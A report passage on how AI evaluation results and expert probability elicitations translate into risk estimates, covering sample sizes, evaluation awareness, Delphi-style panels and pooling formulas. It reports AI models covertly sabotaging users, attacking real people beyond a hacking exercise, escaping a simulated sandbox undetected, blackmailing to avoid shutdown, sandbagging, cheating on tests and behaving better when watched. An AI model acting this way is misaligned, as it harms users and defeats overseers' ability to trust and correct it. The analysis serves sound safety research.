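Gemini's 55% rate is almost certainly far higher than the average rate at which it sabotages users in ordinary use, because Lynch and colleagues wrote, ran and revised scenarios in search of striking failures. The comparison between models is biased for a different reason. The researchers developed this scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and a model with a low rate may have a weakness that a slightly different scenario would expose. Twenty runs is also a very small sample. Even if the runs were independent, 0 failures in 20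 would be compatible with a true rate of up to 14% in that one scenario.

Small changes to a scenario can change the rate a lot. In another experiment, models had to label transcripts in which an AI had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and the correct label was "non-compliant". Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls when the prompt said that "non-compliant" transcripts would be used to train such refusals out of future models. It was wrong in 27.8% of calls without that sentence, and in 16.7% when the stated consequence was reversed. When the researchers restored the original sentence but defined "non-compliant" more strictly, the rate fell to 6.7%, mostly because the model stopped giving a valid label at all. For Claude Opus 4.8, allowing longer answers raised the measured rate from 50.0% to 74.4%, because the old limit had cut off some answers before they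 reached a label. A mislabelling rate for either model means little unless the prompt is specified.

Rates depend on the set-up even when nobody is trying to provoke misbehaviour. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI had left internet access on, and the safeguards against cyber misuse were off. The 21% rate applies to those conditions and is probably higher than the rate for a product with its safeguards on.

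Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, later edited the model's summary of its earlier work and resumed the worst of these runs in a simulation. When 16 edits indicated that the target was a real person outside the exercise, Mythos 5 continued its attack in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples.

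### Ability that a test does not bring out

Capability elicitation means trying to get a model to show its full ability in a test, for example by giving it good tools, careful prompts and enough time. If elicitation is weak, the model looks less able than it is. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) describes AISI tests that limited models to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of words) per task. The limit makes models easier to compare but understates what they can do. AISI has used up to 100 million tokens in other experiments, and a well-funded attacker would have no reason to stop at 2.5 million.

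A result can also go out of date within weeks. In the same tests, a month after Mythos Preview's initial launch, a newer version of the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack that no model had completed before.

In December 2026, two OpenAI models completed AISI's hardest simulated attack, on the network of a fictional company. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. That is a reasonable description of the models' ability, but the test could still overstate how often attacks on real companies would succeed, because the simulated network had no human defenders and the models ran without the usual safeguards.

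A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's view that a model could do this on dangerous-capability tests, either because people told it to or by its own choice. Cheating can instead make a model look more capable than it is, since a model that exploits a flaw in the test environment can appear to have solved a problem it can't solve. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

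These errors do not cancel for the exploit test, which had 0 successes in 300 attempts. Cheating can only add successes, so it cannot explain a zero, but weak capability elicitation and sandbagging both can. The main reason to doubt such a zero is thus that the true ability may be higher.

### Models that recognise a test

It is harder to settle what a zero means when the model knows it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports growing problems with overseeing advanced models. In one of its findings, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The figure comes from a Chinese news report on the work, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

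Suppose a model behaves well in all 300 runs of a test but says in 96% of them that it may be being tested. Only 12 runs remain in which it voiced no suspicion, and 0 failures in 12 runs gives an upper bound of 22% on the failure rate. Even those 12 may not help much, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

There is decent evidence that models behave better when they think they are being tested, in which case tests understate how often they fail in use. In an older Anthropic scenario, a model could blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did so, but Lynch and colleagues report that its blackmail rate rose to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being in a test. The suppression might also have affected the model in other ways. The speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research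 group FAR.AI, describes a similar increase in covert behaviour after researchers removed reasoning about being tested.

*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of models that control robots, offers weaker evidence. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test, and in 39% of the other hazardous episodes. The two groups of episodes may have differed in other ways.

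Recognising a test can also raise a model's failure rate. A model that correctly concludes that its environment is simulated may go ahead with an attack because nobody can get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded GPT-6 Astra from some results because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the conclusions. They still advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously when a model has called its environment simulated. In the real incident, Mythos 5 attacked real people while describing them as part of the exercise, so a model's belief that nothing is real offers little protection in use. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) offers another possible explanation, that models misbehave because they think researchers want to see it.

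Often nobody knows which effect is larger. Gemini 3.1 Pro suspected a test in 12 of its 20 runs in the sabotage scenario. It tampered covertly in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight, a difference far too small to be informative. Anthropic found in its own audit of Mythos 5.2 that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gave little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The complaint seems fair, because without that estimate a reader cannot tell whether to adjust the results up or down.

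More realistic tests should reduce the problem. Simply telling a model that it is in real use does not work very well. In the sycophancy study, models given such a prompt still put the probability of a test at 15% to 55%. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) had more success by imitating real conversations with GPT-5.2. On three measures of test recognition, the rates in the simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, much closer than the rates in traditional alignment tests were. But evaluators measure recognition with detectors that make mistakes. In *Propensity Inference* (2026), a manual review found that every case of apparent suspicion a classifier had flagged in models other than Claude was either a false alarm or ambiguous.

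### The judgement between test and use

Suppose Ana and Ben, the two evaluators from the earlier example, want to know how often Gemini 3.1 Pro would covertly sabotage work in 10 million real sessions as an agent. Counting only situations like the one in the test, they could calculate

expected events = number of sessions × share of sessions like the scenario × rate in such sessions

Ana and Ben both use the test's 55% failure rate for the last term. Ana thinks 1 session in 100,000 resembles the scenario, so she expects 55 acts of sabotage. Ben thinks 1 in 10 million does, so he expects about half of one. The 95% interval for 11 failures in 20 runs is 34% to 74%, so sampling error can change either answer by a factor of about two. Their disagreement about the share of sessions that resemble the scenario changes the answer by a factor of 100, and twenty more runs of the test would not resolve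 that disagreement.

Even choosing which test rate to carry over takes judgement. 凤凰网科技 reports that in an AISI test with the safeguards off, Mythos 5.2 got out of a weakly protected simulated environment without triggering an alert in 45% of the attempts it made. That figure excludes runs in which the model refused, which were 64% of its total. If it refused equally often in that environment, the rate over all runs there was about 16%. Someone who expects the model to refuse just as often in real use should start from 16%, while someone who thinks it refused only because it recognised a test should start from 45%.

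AISI found that neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. It called the result encouraging but did not conclude that they would never undermine such work in real conditions, because the models might have recognised the test and because it covered few scenarios.

An evaluator can report only the count, but whoever uses it to decide whether to release the model has to assume something about how common the tested situations are, how much ability the test missed, and how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. If they apply the test rate unchanged to real use, they are assuming that the corrections for these factors cancel out, and that assumption is also a credence, even if the report contains only rates.

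## How probabilities are drawn out of experts

Ana and Ben disagreed by a factor of 100 about how many real sessions resemble a test scenario, and each could have produced a figure in seconds. The organisers of an expert elicitation use a slower process. They choose a panel, put the same written question to everyone, collect private answers with reasons, let the experts see one another's answers, and then usually ask again. In *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021) dismiss informal methods of consulting experts as unscientific, but admit that nobody has properly tested some of the standard advice for formal methods.

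### The panel and the question

Reputation is a poor guide to who should be on a panel. Hanea and colleagues cite research that found no correlation between how well people judge uncertain facts and their credentials or peer recommendations. They advise organisers to choose experts who differ in knowledge, age, experience and gender, as a rough sign of different ways of thinking. Five to 12 people are usually enough. With fewer than five, one odd answer can move the average a lot, and beyond 12 each extra person adds very little.

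The choice of panel can change the answer enormously. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting exercise, the median biorisk expert put the chance of extinction from engineered pathogens at 1%. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record in forecasting contests, put it at 0.01%, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

Parry, Williams and colleagues found the same ordering in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, on a question that was soon resolved. They surveyed forecasters about a randomised trial in which novices attempted three core laboratory tasks, some with AI models and some with only the internet. The median virologist expected 40% of the novices with models to complete all three tasks and the median superforecaster expected 16%, but only 5.2% did. The survey included just 17 virologists and 30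 superforecasters, so the gap between the groups is uncertain.

Hanea and colleagues want every question to have an answer that events could in principle settle. "Could this model help a terrorist?" doesn't meet this standard, because two experts can mean different things by "could". "Will a human-caused epidemic kill more than 100,000 people in 2028?" is much better because it specifies an event, a threshold and a year, although investigators might still disagree about whether people caused the epidemic.

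Many organisers ask experts for the lowest probability that seems realistic, then the highest, and only then a best guess. This order is meant to limit anchoring, the habit of adjusting too little from an initial number. An expert who has just had to think of reasons for both 2% and 30% should be less attached to the first number that came to mind. Hanea and colleagues recommend the practice for one-off events but call its benefit a "sensible but insufficiently tested intuition".

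The meaning of the range depends on the question. If the question is about a rate, such as how many attempts in 1,000 would succeed, the low and high figures can show how the expert's credence is spread over possible rates, as in Ana's table. A one-off event has no such rate, and it is hard to say what would make a range of "2% to 30%" right or wrong. Hanea and colleagues would still ask for the range, to make the expert think, but would use only the best guess in later calculations.

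### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

Organisers also have to decide how much the experts may influence one another. Discussion can correct a misreading or bring out evidence that only one person knew, but a confident expert can also talk the others into a mistake. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) describes several procedures that handle this differently, including Delphi, IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) and SHELF (the Sheffield elicitation framework).

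| | Delphi | IDEA | SHELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | Private | Private | Private, with a facilitator |
| What experts then learn | A summary of the group's answers | The other experts' answers | The other experts' answers |
| Discussion | None | Led by a facilitator | Led by a facilitator, usually in one room |
| Final answer | Private, after one or more further rounds | Private, after the discussion | One set of probabilities from the whole group |

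In all three procedures, experts first answer privately, so their initial estimates can't be anchored to a colleague's. However, a number in the question itself can still influence those estimates.

Delphi does the most to limit pressure from individuals, because the experts never talk and do not know who gave which answer. They can still see the middle of the group's answers and drift towards it. Some organisers run rounds until the panel reaches a consensus, but Soares and colleagues note that the definition of consensus for a single value has varied from 51% to 80% agreement. A version from the European Food Safety Authority stops after a fixed number of rounds and combines the final answers, so it doesn't need to define consensus.

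In IDEA, experts discuss the questions together and then answer alone. Methods Blog's *Who to Trust?* (2018) describes the first step as clarifying what the questions mean. The later discussion serves a similar purpose, letting experts share evidence and notice when they have read a question differently. They don't have to agree, and someone who stayed quiet can still record a dissenting estimate afterwards.

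SHELF is the most exposed to group pressure because the session has to end with a single set of probabilities. It relies on an experienced facilitator to limit this pressure. If the experts can't agree, the facilitator instead asks what a rational impartial observer would conclude about the group's views. A dissenter can then accept the result as a fair summary while keeping a different opinion.

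Hanea and colleagues knew of no experiment large enough to show which procedure gives the best answers, so the case for each rests mostly on what psychologists know about groups in general.

### A pilot with hacking puzzles

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, used IDEA to find out what a benchmark score might mean for a real attack. The benchmark, Cybench, has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, each listed with the fastest human team's solving time. The researchers chose five puzzles related to malware, with times between 7 minutes and five and a half hours.

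In their scenario, a cybercrime group sends carefully targeted emails to get into the systems of a large American company, installs malware, and steals data or money. The experts estimated the group's chance of success at only one of the scenario's six steps, developing and deploying the malware. They had to assume that the emails had worked and that no safeguard kept the group from using the model's full abilities. For each puzzle, they estimated how likely the group would be to succeed if that were the hardest puzzle its AI model could solve. The researchers told them that the chance without a model was 25%, a figure professional forecasters had supplied in another study.

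Each puzzle took 15 minutes. The experts spent half of that time reading and writing a first answer with a short reason, then discussed the answers for five minutes and revised them. The researchers invited 20 experts, and nine took part, split into two groups. Two left after the first hour, and the researchers discarded the answers of two others who had misunderstood the question. That left seven people's answers for the two easiest puzzles and five people's for the rest.

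| Fastest human team's time | Group A's final answers | Group B's final answers | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28%, 29%, 28%, 28% | 25.5%, 30%, 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 42 minutes | 45%, 41%, 35%, 45% | 27%, 28%, 28% | 35.6% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 40%, 32%, 45% | 30%, 30% | 35.4% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 60%, 55%, 60% | 33%, 33% | 48.2% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70%, 70%, 75% | 38%, 38% | 58.2% |

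Murray and colleagues report that the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, raised the attackers' chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. They estimate 40% to 65% for a model that had mastered the whole benchmark. The panel was more divided than this second range suggests. On the hardest puzzle, the five final answers averaged about 58%, but three were above the range and two were below it.

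The groups differed over what the puzzles measure. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that can solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that each puzzle is an isolated problem, while real malware involves many connected ones. They also thought that few criminals know how to use a model well. Murray and colleagues conclude that more puzzles would not resolve the disagreement. They would prefer uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a realistic task when they have a model.

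Discussion also changed some experts' answers. On the easiest puzzle, one expert in Group B went from 75% to 30%, perhaps after correcting a misreading. On the fourth, where two members of Group A had answered 55% and 60%, the third went from 40% to 55%. That expert may have learned something or simply given way, and the numbers would look the same in either case. If all five had sat in one group, their answers might have ended up much closer together, and readers would not have known that the panel could divide like this.

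Two features of the design may have biased the answers. Every expert saw the 25% baseline, and no comparison group saw a different one, so nobody knows how strongly it anchored them. The puzzles also came in order of difficulty, and some experts said they felt inclined to raise their answer each time.

The wording also left out details the experts wanted, such as how well the company defended itself and how long the attackers had. Some asked whether the model could solve a puzzle every time or only once in several attempts, which is the difference between success per attempt and pass@k. Murray and colleagues noticed that experts had assumed different answers to these questions.

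Jakub Krys, who has worked on workshops of this kind, defends asking experts the narrower questions over the simpler approach of showing them a model and asking how much harm it will do in a year. He says experts found the narrower questions easier to reason about and reached consensus more easily. He is less sure that this advantage remains once analysts combine the answers into a full risk model, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out to do.

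### Questions with a condition attached

The Cybench question was about how likely an outcome would be if a model had a certain capability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a larger study that used the same kind of question. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalist forecasters, how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert answered 0.3%.

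The institute then asked the panel to suppose that AI models had reached various levels of ability by early 2026. The median expert's probability rose to 1.5% on the assumption that a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting of virology experiments.

A person's conditional and unconditional answers have to fit together:

P(epidemic) = P(epidemic if score reached) × P(score reached) + P(epidemic if not) × P(score not reached)

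Someone who gives 0.3% overall and 1.5% if the score is reached must think the model has at most a 20% chance of reaching it in time, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. These two figures are medians, so perhaps no single expert gave both. But most participants did expect the score to be reached only after 2030. Working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top virologists by April 2025.

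The early result could be a reason for more worry, if AI was advancing faster than the experts had believed, or for less, if the test was easier than it looked. It therefore does not follow that every expert should have immediately raised their estimate to 1.5%.

To estimate the effect of safeguards, the study used a different condition, in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. The median expert put the risk of an epidemic at 1.25% in that case. The institute then added two kinds of safeguard. AI companies would keep their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round safeguards. Major economies would require companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. With both kinds in place, the median fell to 0.4%.

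At face value, the experts' estimates imply that the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk, cutting it from 0.95 percentage points above the baseline to 0.1. But the experts had to imagine these measures working at full scale. Their estimates also can't be compared with the 1.5%, because the panel did not start from the condition behind that figure.

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* asked respondents to suppose that AI had made the ability to develop elite exploits widely available. Under that assumption, the median probability of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. A company can use such an answer to decide what to test for, but readers who want to know the actual risk also need the probability that the assumption is true.

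A median can hide wide disagreement when the probabilities are this small. Parry and colleagues also asked their 77 forecasters about a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, defined as at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters answered 0.005% or less and a quarter answered 1% or more, a 200-fold difference.

Three months later, 65 of them learned the result of the laboratory trial, saw one another's forecasts and answered again. Their median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the middle half of the answers covered a much narrower range. Because they saw the trial result and the other forecasts together, nobody can tell how much of the new agreement came from the evidence rather than from conforming to the group.

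### A panel of 272

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to weapons, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. In the later rounds, the experts saw charts of the group's answers and other people's anonymous reasons, and could revise their own answers.

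The panel's mean probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming nobody took further measures against AI risks. The highest mean was 21.5% (95% interval 16.9% to 26.4%), for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. The mean for this risk fell to 12% assuming pragmatic, cost-effective measures.

A panel of this size can compare many risks at once and collect reasons from people in very different lines of work, which the five experts left at the end of the Cybench pilot could not do. Experts rated only the risks in their own fields, but each risk still had between 34 and 163 raters, enough for a fairly stable average. However, the interval of 16.9% to 26.4% shows only how much the average might change with a different set of similar experts. If most of them share a mistake, adding more like them will narrow the interval without bringing it closer to the truth.

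The definition of "catastrophic" included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, and unquantified harms such as the global collapse of democracy, so two experts who both gave 20% could have been thinking of quite different events. The financial threshold had been $10 billion until a pilot test showed that some risks already cause more damage than that every year. Raising it left a gap, so a loss of $50 billion was neither "severe" nor "catastrophic".

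Saeri and colleagues kept their description of "pragmatic" measures short because a specific figure, such as a share of national income, might have anchored the answers. As a result, each expert could imagine a different set of policies. The risk categories also overlap. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", so it is hard to see how anyone could score the two forecasts separately in 2030. The overlap is also a reason not to add the 24 probabilities together, and the researchers did not ask how likely at least one catastrophe was.

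Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower figures, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Saeri and colleagues attribute this partly to a stricter definition of catastrophe, which in one tournament required about 800 million deaths. They also point out that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. The published figures aren't enough to separate these explanations.

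### Wording and very small probabilities

For very rare events, how a question is asked can affect estimates more than who is asked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which college graduates estimated the size of existential risks from AI. Their answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked, roughly the gap between 1 in 20 and 1 in 20 million. People gave much lower estimates when they were shown example odds for other unlikely events.

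Neither set of answers seems likely to reflect a settled belief. Someone facing an empty percentage box may treat 1% as the smallest sensible answer. Reading about events with odds of one in several million gives people a better sense of how small a probability can be, but they may also anchor on those examples. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* suggests that the effect could be weaker among AI researchers, who know the subject and are used to numbers. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

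The response scale in the 272-expert study raises the same concern. An expert who thought a catastrophe had a 1 in 10,000 chance would have had to give it 0.01 points out of 100. Some may well have rounded up to 1 point, a hundred times as much. Saeri and colleagues did not try a version with odds, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

Differing time horizons also cause confusion, although converting between them is simple if each year carries the same independent risk. The earlier formula for the chance of at least one event in many uses then applies to years too, so an annual risk of 0.3% comes to about 1.5% over five years. The Delphi panel's 21.5% over five years likewise comes to about 4.7% a year. A reader who compares the institute's 0.3% with the panel's 21.5% is comparing different periods as well as different events.

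People's probability estimates are not reliably consistent. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, a 2017 survey of AI experts, asked about future events in two ways. One version asked for the year by which an event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening, and the other asked for the probability that it would happen within 10, 25 or 50 years. A consistent person's answers to both would lie on a single curve of probability over time, but the paper reports that the wording affected the results of every prediction question. Earlier forecasting research had found similar differences but had not established which version was more accurate.

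An organiser who has to ask about a very rare event can at least ask half the panel for percentages and the other half for odds, and publish both results. If the results differ by a factor of 1,000, readers will know not to give much weight to a change from 0.3% to 0.4%.

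## How several experts' probabilities are merged into one

Suppose three experts go through a careful elicitation and still disagree about how likely a certain AI model is to contribute to a catastrophe in the next five years. Carl says 0.1%, Dora says 1% and Emil says 20%. Getting a single number for a risk report requires pooling these answers, and the usual rules give results from 1% to 7%.

### Mean, median and average odds

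The arithmetic mean is (0.1% + 1% + 20%) ÷ 3, or about 7.0%. The median is the middle answer, 1%. The geometric mean of odds takes a little more work. The analyst turns each probability p into odds, p ÷ (1 − p), multiplies the three odds together, takes the cube root, and turns the result back into a probability:

(0.001001 × 0.010101 × 0.25)^(1/3) ≈ 0.01362

0.01362 ÷ 1.01362 ≈ 1.3%

The mean makes sense for someone who thinks one of the three experts is right but has no idea which. Each of the three probabilities, 0.1%, 1% and 20%, then has a one-in-three chance of being the right one, and their average is 7.0%. Emil's 20% accounts for nearly all of that. If Carl lowered his estimate from 0.1% to one in a million, the mean would still round to 7.0%.

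The median uses only the order of the answers, so Emil could say 2% or 90% without changing it. This is useful if he has misread the question, as some experts did in the Cybench pilot, but it discards important information if he knows something the others don't.

Under the geometric mean of odds, an expert who lowers an estimate from 1% to 0.1% changes the merged odds by about the same factor as one who raises it from 1% to 10%. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) gives a reason to use this method, based on Bayes' rule. Each piece of evidence multiplies a person's odds, so it adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds. Taking the geometric mean of the odds averages these logarithms, and therefore averages the experts' evidence.

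The weakness of this rule is that one very low probability can greatly reduce the pooled value. If Carl said one in a million, the pooled value would drop tenfold, to 0.14%, and if he said zero, it would be zero whatever Dora and Emil thought. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) has a two-person example in which 0.1% and 50% pool to about 3%, while their arithmetic mean is about 25%.

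### What linear and logarithmic pools preserve

The arithmetic mean is the simplest linear pool. In general, a linear pool gives expert i a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and sets

P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + w₂P₂(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A)

for every event A. A logarithmic pool starts from a list of outcomes of which exactly one will happen, and gives each outcome x the probability

P(x) = c × P₁(x)^w₁ × P₂(x)^w₂ × … × Pₙ(x)^wₙ

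where c scales the results so that they add up to 100%. With equal weights and only two outcomes, this is the geometric mean of odds.

The two pools behave differently when someone divides an event into parts. Suppose the catastrophe would come from either a biological attack or a cyberattack, but not both.

| | Biological | Cyber | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carl | 0.09% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Dora | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1% |
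| Emil | 0.2% | 19.8% | 20% |
| Linear pool | 0.26% | 6.77% | 7.03% |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.22% | 0.50% | 0.72% |

The linear pool gives 7.03% whether the analyst pools the two parts and adds them or pools the totals directly. The logarithmic pool gives 0.72% one way and 1.3% the other, although no expert has changed their mind. It comes out lower when the analyst pools the parts because Carl, Dora and Emil also disagree about which kind of attack is likelier. (The median has the same trouble, since the two middle answers, 0.2% and 0.5%, add up to 0.7% and the median total is 1%.)

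A linear pool bases each event's probability solely on the probabilities the experts gave that event. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, point out that nobody can therefore manipulate the result by adding or removing other events. They also cite a theorem that, with more than two possible outcomes, only linear pools have this property while also preserving unanimous opinions. However, each expert's weight must be the same for all events. An analyst who trusts Dora more on biology and Emil more on hacking can't reflect that in a linear pool, because the resulting probabilities may not sum to 1.

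The logarithmic pool does better when new evidence arrives. Suppose all three experts agree that a new test result is four times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Each should then multiply their odds of catastrophe by four.

| | Pool first, then update | Update first, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 23.2% | 18.1% |
| Logarithmic pool | 5.2% | 5.2% |

Statisticians call a pooling formula externally Bayesian if it gives the same result whether the update on new evidence comes before or after the experts' probabilities are merged. Genest (1984) proved in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that the logarithmic pool is the only such formula under certain technical conditions. A linear pool lacks this property, so whoever decides when to release a test result can influence the pooled probability, perhaps unintentionally.

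The only formula with both properties is to copy a single expert, which is useless. People have disagreed about how much this matters. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that Genest and Zidek's review *Combining Probability Distributions* (1986) criticised judging pools by these inconsistencies. They argued that a pooled distribution isn't any one person's belief, so it need not behave like one.

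One can also doubt that the linear pool's property is desirable. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) describes a man who asks two professors whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. Their answers to the second question show that one professor deserves no weight. A linear pool with fixed weights does not use this information when combining their answers to the first. Similarly, if Emil's 20% depended on a plainly impossible kind of attack, an analyst should take that into account.

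The linear pool seems the better choice for a report that breaks total risk down by type of threat, since readers will add up the parts. The logarithmic pool is more convenient for a running estimate that the same panel will revise after each new test. Neither consideration helps determine whether 7.0% or 1.3% is closer to the truth.

### Extremizing

Averages of probabilities tend to be too close to 50%. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, attribute part of this to the limits of the probability scale. Someone whose considered view is 1% can err upwards by many percentage points but downwards by at most one, so random errors raise the average. Baron and colleagues note that the median doesn't have this problem and that the mean of the log odds arguably doesn't either.

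The other reason is that experts know different things. Dietrich and List imagine climate experts who each start with a much lower probability for an event and raise it to 90% because of private evidence. Together they have more evidence than any one of them, so the group's probability should be above 90%. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) shows that a weighted average can't do this because it doesn't pool the forecasters' information.

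Extremizing means pushing the pooled value outwards to correct for this. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a forum post, describes the usual method, which is to raise the pooled odds to a power a that is greater than 1:

extremized odds = (pooled odds)^a

With a = 2, the panel's 1.3% becomes 0.019%, or about 1 in 5,400.

There is decent evidence that combining experts' log odds works for ordinary forecasting questions. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested a formula with one adjustable parameter on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts, and it did better than several widely used rules. In *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, Turner and colleagues (2014) corrected each person's forecasts for systematic error and then averaged the log odds. This improved the Brier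 score, a standard measure of forecasting error, by 26.7% compared with simple averaging. However, *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* notes that linear pooling often beats more sophisticated methods, which tend to fit the quirks of past data.

I'd be much more careful with AI catastrophes, for two reasons.

There are no past cases to calibrate the power a against. It is also unclear whether the combined probability should be higher or lower than the experts' own. Suppose that Carl, Dora and Emil all say 1%, each based on separate evidence. If they all started from 10%, their evidence was reassuring, and combining it gives about 0.008%. But the combined probability is about 51% if they all started from 0.1%, because their evidence was then alarming.

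The usual formula pushes any probability below 50% towards zero, so it would make the answer worse in the alarming case. Satopää and Ungar's version is more sensible because it pushes away from the average probability the experts would have given before they had any information. For AI catastrophes, though, the experts may disagree about that starting point as much as about anything else.

Extremizing is wrong if the experts all have the same information. If three people read the same evidence and all conclude 1%, their agreement is no reason to go lower or higher. Dietrich and List note that experts can come to have the same information when they discuss a question before answering, as panels do in IDEA and SHELF. Members of real panels usually share some of their information but not all of it, and *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* shows that the right amount of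 extremizing depends on how information is spread among the forecasters.

### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

Equal weights make sense if nobody can tell which experts are better. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a four-step method, known as the classical model, to try to identify the better ones.

1. Along with the questions of interest, the experts answer about ten test questions from their own field. The analysts know the true answers or soon will. For each quantity, an expert typically gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.
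2. The analysts score each expert's statistical accuracy, which is roughly the probability that an expert with honest ranges would do this badly by chance. If seven of ten true values fall outside someone's 90% ranges, that probability is about 9 in a million.
3. They also score informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges, and multiply the two scores.
4. Experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off get no weight. The others get weights in proportion to their combined scores, and the analysts use those weights in a linear pool.

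The choice of weights can change the pooled value a lot. If Carl earned a weight of 70%, Dora 30% and Emil zero, the example panel's pooled value would be 0.37%. If Carl and Emil swapped weights, it would be 14.3%.

Many experts do badly on the test questions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, found that only 133 of 516 experts had ranges that passed a conventional 5% test of statistical accuracy. They also tested whether the differences between experts were just luck by shuffling each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times. The real panel's average accuracy was higher than that of 95% of the shuffled panels in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected from luck alone.

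Showing that the weights improve answers to new questions is harder, because the answers to the questions of interest rarely become known. Researchers instead use cross-validation, calculating the weights from some of the test questions and scoring the pool on the rest. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) used 80% of the questions to set the weights and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the count to 42 of 49. The advantage came from narrower ranges, since the weighted pools had slightly lower statistical accuracy than the equal-weight pools.

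Earlier checks were less favourable. Colson and Cooke recount that Robert Clemen, who first raised the issue, found that performance weights did better in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies but none across 40. These critics removed one test question at a time and predicted it from the others.

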